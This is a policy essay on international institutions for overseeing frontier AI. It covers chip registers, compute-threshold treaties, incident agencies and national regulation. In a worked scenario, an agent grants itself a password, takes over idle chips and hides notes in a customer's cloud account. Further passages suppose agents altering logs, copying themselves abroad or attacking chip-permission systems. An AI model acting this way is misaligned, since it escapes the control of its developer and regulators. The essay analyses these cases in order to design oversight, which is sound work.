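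To track the chips, governments would need a register, which could start with reports from only six companies. They could check a chip's location by sending it a coded query and timing the response. If a chip were diverted from Europe to China, its response would arrive about 80 milliseconds late, because the signal would travel an extra 8,000 km each way at about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. That delay is much longer, and so easier to detect, than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

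The chip agreement mainly guards against misuse by keeping powerful hardware away from governments that might abuse it or let others do so. The risk assessments and tests would do more to address loss of control. Belfield expects the agency's members to be US allies and not to include China, so the agency could not inspect the country with the second-largest share of AI computing power. He concedes that the chip agreement might antagonise China, but points out that US export controls already deny China advanced chips and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

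Belfield's agency would also promote the use of AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. This would help attract poorer countries, but it would give the agency a conflict of interest that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to avoid in their own regulators.

### Stopping the largest training runs

Another approach is to stop developers from training the most dangerous models. An essay in *Persuasion* argues for a moratorium on the grounds that international security depends on people controlling the most dangerous weapons, and that superintelligent systems would not allow this control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty for such a halt. MIRI considers human extinction a plausible result of building superintelligence.

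The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council and try to bring in every other state. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the upper limit. The size of a run would be enough to trigger these rules, so nobody would have to prove that a model is dangerous. Members would also find existing chips and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, if necessary, take steps to disrupt the project.

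The treaty would restrict some AI research as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a model takes C operations today, developers could match it within a limit L after

t = ln(C/L) / ln 3

years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which gives t ≈ 1.3 years. By mid-2026, then, the limit would already have allowed a model as capable as R1. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That seems optimistic, since a new algorithm may leave no physical trace until someone trains a model with it.

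The treaty is mainly meant to prevent loss of control, but it has less effect on models that already exist. Scher and colleagues say governments must act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Otherwise they would also have to control how people use finished models, which would be more intrusive. The models in the July incident did limited damage, but the incident makes it less certain that governments can still act in time.

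A cluster at the 16-chip limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, so it is of little use for secret training. But a terabyte model needs only 13 chips, so an escaped system could run on a cluster of this size that nobody monitors.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty they propose, and suggest building up to it in stages. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. His argument holds if every government expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control its own may prefer to keep building, as some governments did with nuclear weapons.

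### Joint research and the Call for Control

Two of the other bodies that Ho and colleagues describe would build or study AI instead of policing it. One, the AI Safety Project, would be modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Governments such as the United States and Britain, companies and campaign groups would probably start it, and other countries could join later. It could not give orders or halt anything. Its work would matter most for loss of control, because inspectors cannot require a method of control that nobody has invented. But it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models.

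The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. It could offer this access as an incentive to accept safety rules, and use its own models to repair security flaws in vital infrastructure. These repairs would help against both misuse and runaway agents, though a model good enough to find such flaws could also exploit them. The fourth body, a commission that reports on the science, would resemble the UN's existing scientific panel and could only inform governments' decisions.

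The institution proposed in the Call for Control would be open to all UN members and would convene them when a model crossed a capability threshold. The Call specifies no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a mandatory global testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcoming such calls but saying that the urgency required "practical solutions".

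The proposed trigger would suit a new model with dangerous abilities, whether the fear is misuse or loss of control. It would work less well for an incident, because the Call provides for a meeting only when a model crosses a threshold, and a model on sale may have done so months before it does anything unexpected. Signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the Call doesn't provide for a meeting or an order to stop in response to such a report.

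### One runaway model and two agencies

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips in two data centres, has declared all of them and has followed every rule. One of its models is an agent that maintains the company's software. Without being told to, the agent creates a password for itself, starts jobs on 200 idle chips and stores its notes in a customer's cloud account.

Suppose an inspectorate looking for diverted chips counts all 50,000 and confirms that each is in the right place. The usage report shows 200 more busy chips than usual, which is 0.4% of the total and could easily be normal variation. Those 200 chips would need about 16 years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The inspectors correctly report that they found no diversion.

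Now suppose the developer also answers to an incident agency, which evaluates models, receives incident reports and can order a halt. Before the developer put the agent to work, the agency ran 1,000 trials with a planted password, and the agent never used it. This is reassuring, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the 95% upper bound after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the developer runs 20,000 copies and each gets one such opportunity, up to 60 might use the password. The agency therefore allowed the developer to use the agent only with live monitoring.

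On Monday night the monitor detects the new password. The developer has to report it within an hour, even without knowing the cause. The cloud company reports the strange notes in its customer's account. Neither company knows what the other has seen, but the agency can match the two reports. It orders the developer to stop the agent and the cloud company to freeze the account.

A developer that follows every rule may still need to be ordered to stop an AI agent. Suppose an alarm indicates that the agent is escaping, and there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real. A real escape would do $1 billion of damage, and halting the agent would cost $30 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so stopping is worthwhile. But if the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss would be $20 million, and it would keep the agent running. Full liability would correct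 this in principle, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

At these odds, nine out of ten halts would be unnecessary, so developers would probably press governments to abolish the power. The agency would also learn nothing if the monitor missed the password or the agent altered the logs. If the agent had already copied itself abroad, stopping the developer's version would not stop the copy.

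The inspectorate does better than the incident agency if a government trains a hacking model in a hidden data centre. Such a government would not report incidents or invite testers, so the incident agency might hear of the model only from its victims. Inspectors who track chips could find the site before training was complete.

The IAEA, ICAO and WHO cannot order a company to stop, so an international power to halt an AI system would be new. A more realistic arrangement would let the agency request a halt and oblige the national regulator to order one within a fixed time.

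### Where the two tasks conflict

Sharing protective methods helps other developers keep control of their systems, but it can also help them build more powerful ones. In the AI Safety Project, researchers with access to a model could copy its weights, use its answers to imitate it, or learn how to build it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting access to what each study requires. Testers often need only the model's answers, and researchers who study its inner workings may not need the latest version.

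States have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Hatz summarises work by Ding, who studied US cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. For complex technologies, sharing required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investments can increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Even a perfect method of making agents obey would also make them more dependable for a government that orders an attack.

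Openness makes it easier for outsiders to find faults, but it also creates more places from which someone can steal a model. Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has a 2% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If the developer shares them with ten evaluators, the chance of at least one theft rises from 2% to

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

It would be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's premises, as the investigators of the July attack did, but the developer can then restrict what they see. Secrecy is not a reliable alternative. According to Hatz, Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strong as the project's would leave rivals close behind and little time for safety work.

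A single international project would avoid some of these dangers but concentrate power. If five rival developers each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of a system, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5% per year. One project with the same protective measures would have a 1% chance, and no competitor would push it to hurry. But the people in charge could misuse the only system of its kind, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable model to resist them with.

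Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies run such a project with private companies, arguing that it would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single technology company or state. Scher and colleagues warn that on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, so leaving development to companies also concentrates power. Still, China would probably see an American-led project much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

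### The case for one set of tools

Supporters of a halt can reply that the distinction between misuse and loss of control matters less than it seems, because a model that doesn't exist can't be misused or escape. Scher and colleagues propose their treaty mainly because of misalignment, but they expect it to reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states too. Governments could therefore sign it for different reasons.

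The argument is strong for models that nobody has trained yet. For existing models, the same equipment could still help against both misuse and loss of control. Belfield describes chips that need regular signed permission to keep working. If smugglers stole them, or an escaped agent took them over, the authority could withhold permission and the chips would slow down or stop. Older chips would lack this feature, and an agent might attack the system that issues the permissions.

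Suppose the United States and China each held a key to these chips. If withholding one key were enough to stop the chips, either government could shut down the other's AI industry. If both had to withhold their keys, either could keep a runaway system going by refusing to do so. A compromise would let either government stop any chip for a few hours but require both to agree to a longer shutdown.

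Misuse and loss of control would require different procedures, even if the agency used the same equipment for both. Monthly checks of a chip register may be enough to catch a smuggler, but stopping an AI agent requires staff on duty at all hours and authority to act on incomplete evidence. A single office should probably receive all the reports, because deliberate damage and damage that has got out of hand can be hard to tell apart, as the NotPetya worm showed. That office could contain the system first and decide later whether the case belonged to the inspectors or the accident investigators.

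### Would national regulators be enough?

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) lists several alternatives to a new agency for governing AI across borders, including applying existing international law, adapting existing bodies and relying on strict national rules that also affect companies abroad. The last is called the "Brussels effect", after EU rules that foreign companies adopt to keep selling in Europe. The review also warns that states increasingly prefer to extend existing norms and institutions instead of creating new ones.

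Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the Call for Control misidentifies the problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that people are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against computer attacks, and hold developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

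The case for national regulation is stronger than supporters of a treaty tend to admit. Belfield estimates that governance of the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so one competent American regulator could supervise much of it, with legal powers that no international agency is likely to receive. Such a regulator could have required OpenAI to run its monitoring in July.

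But punishment, like inspections, cannot remove the risk that remains even when a developer is careful. The threat of prison could also discourage executives from reporting incidents.

National rules also require governments willing to make them, and a country that restrains its own companies may fear losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A duty to monitor agents would slow a company far less than a halt, so this fear is a much weaker argument against it.

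National regulation alone is hardest to defend once a system has crossed a border. Suppose an American company's AI agent copies itself to a rented server in Ireland. An American regulator can order the company to help, but only Irish authorities can compel the hosting firm to shut the server down. The Irish authorities need a warning they can trust, the legal power to act before anyone has proved a crime, and someone on duty to use that power.
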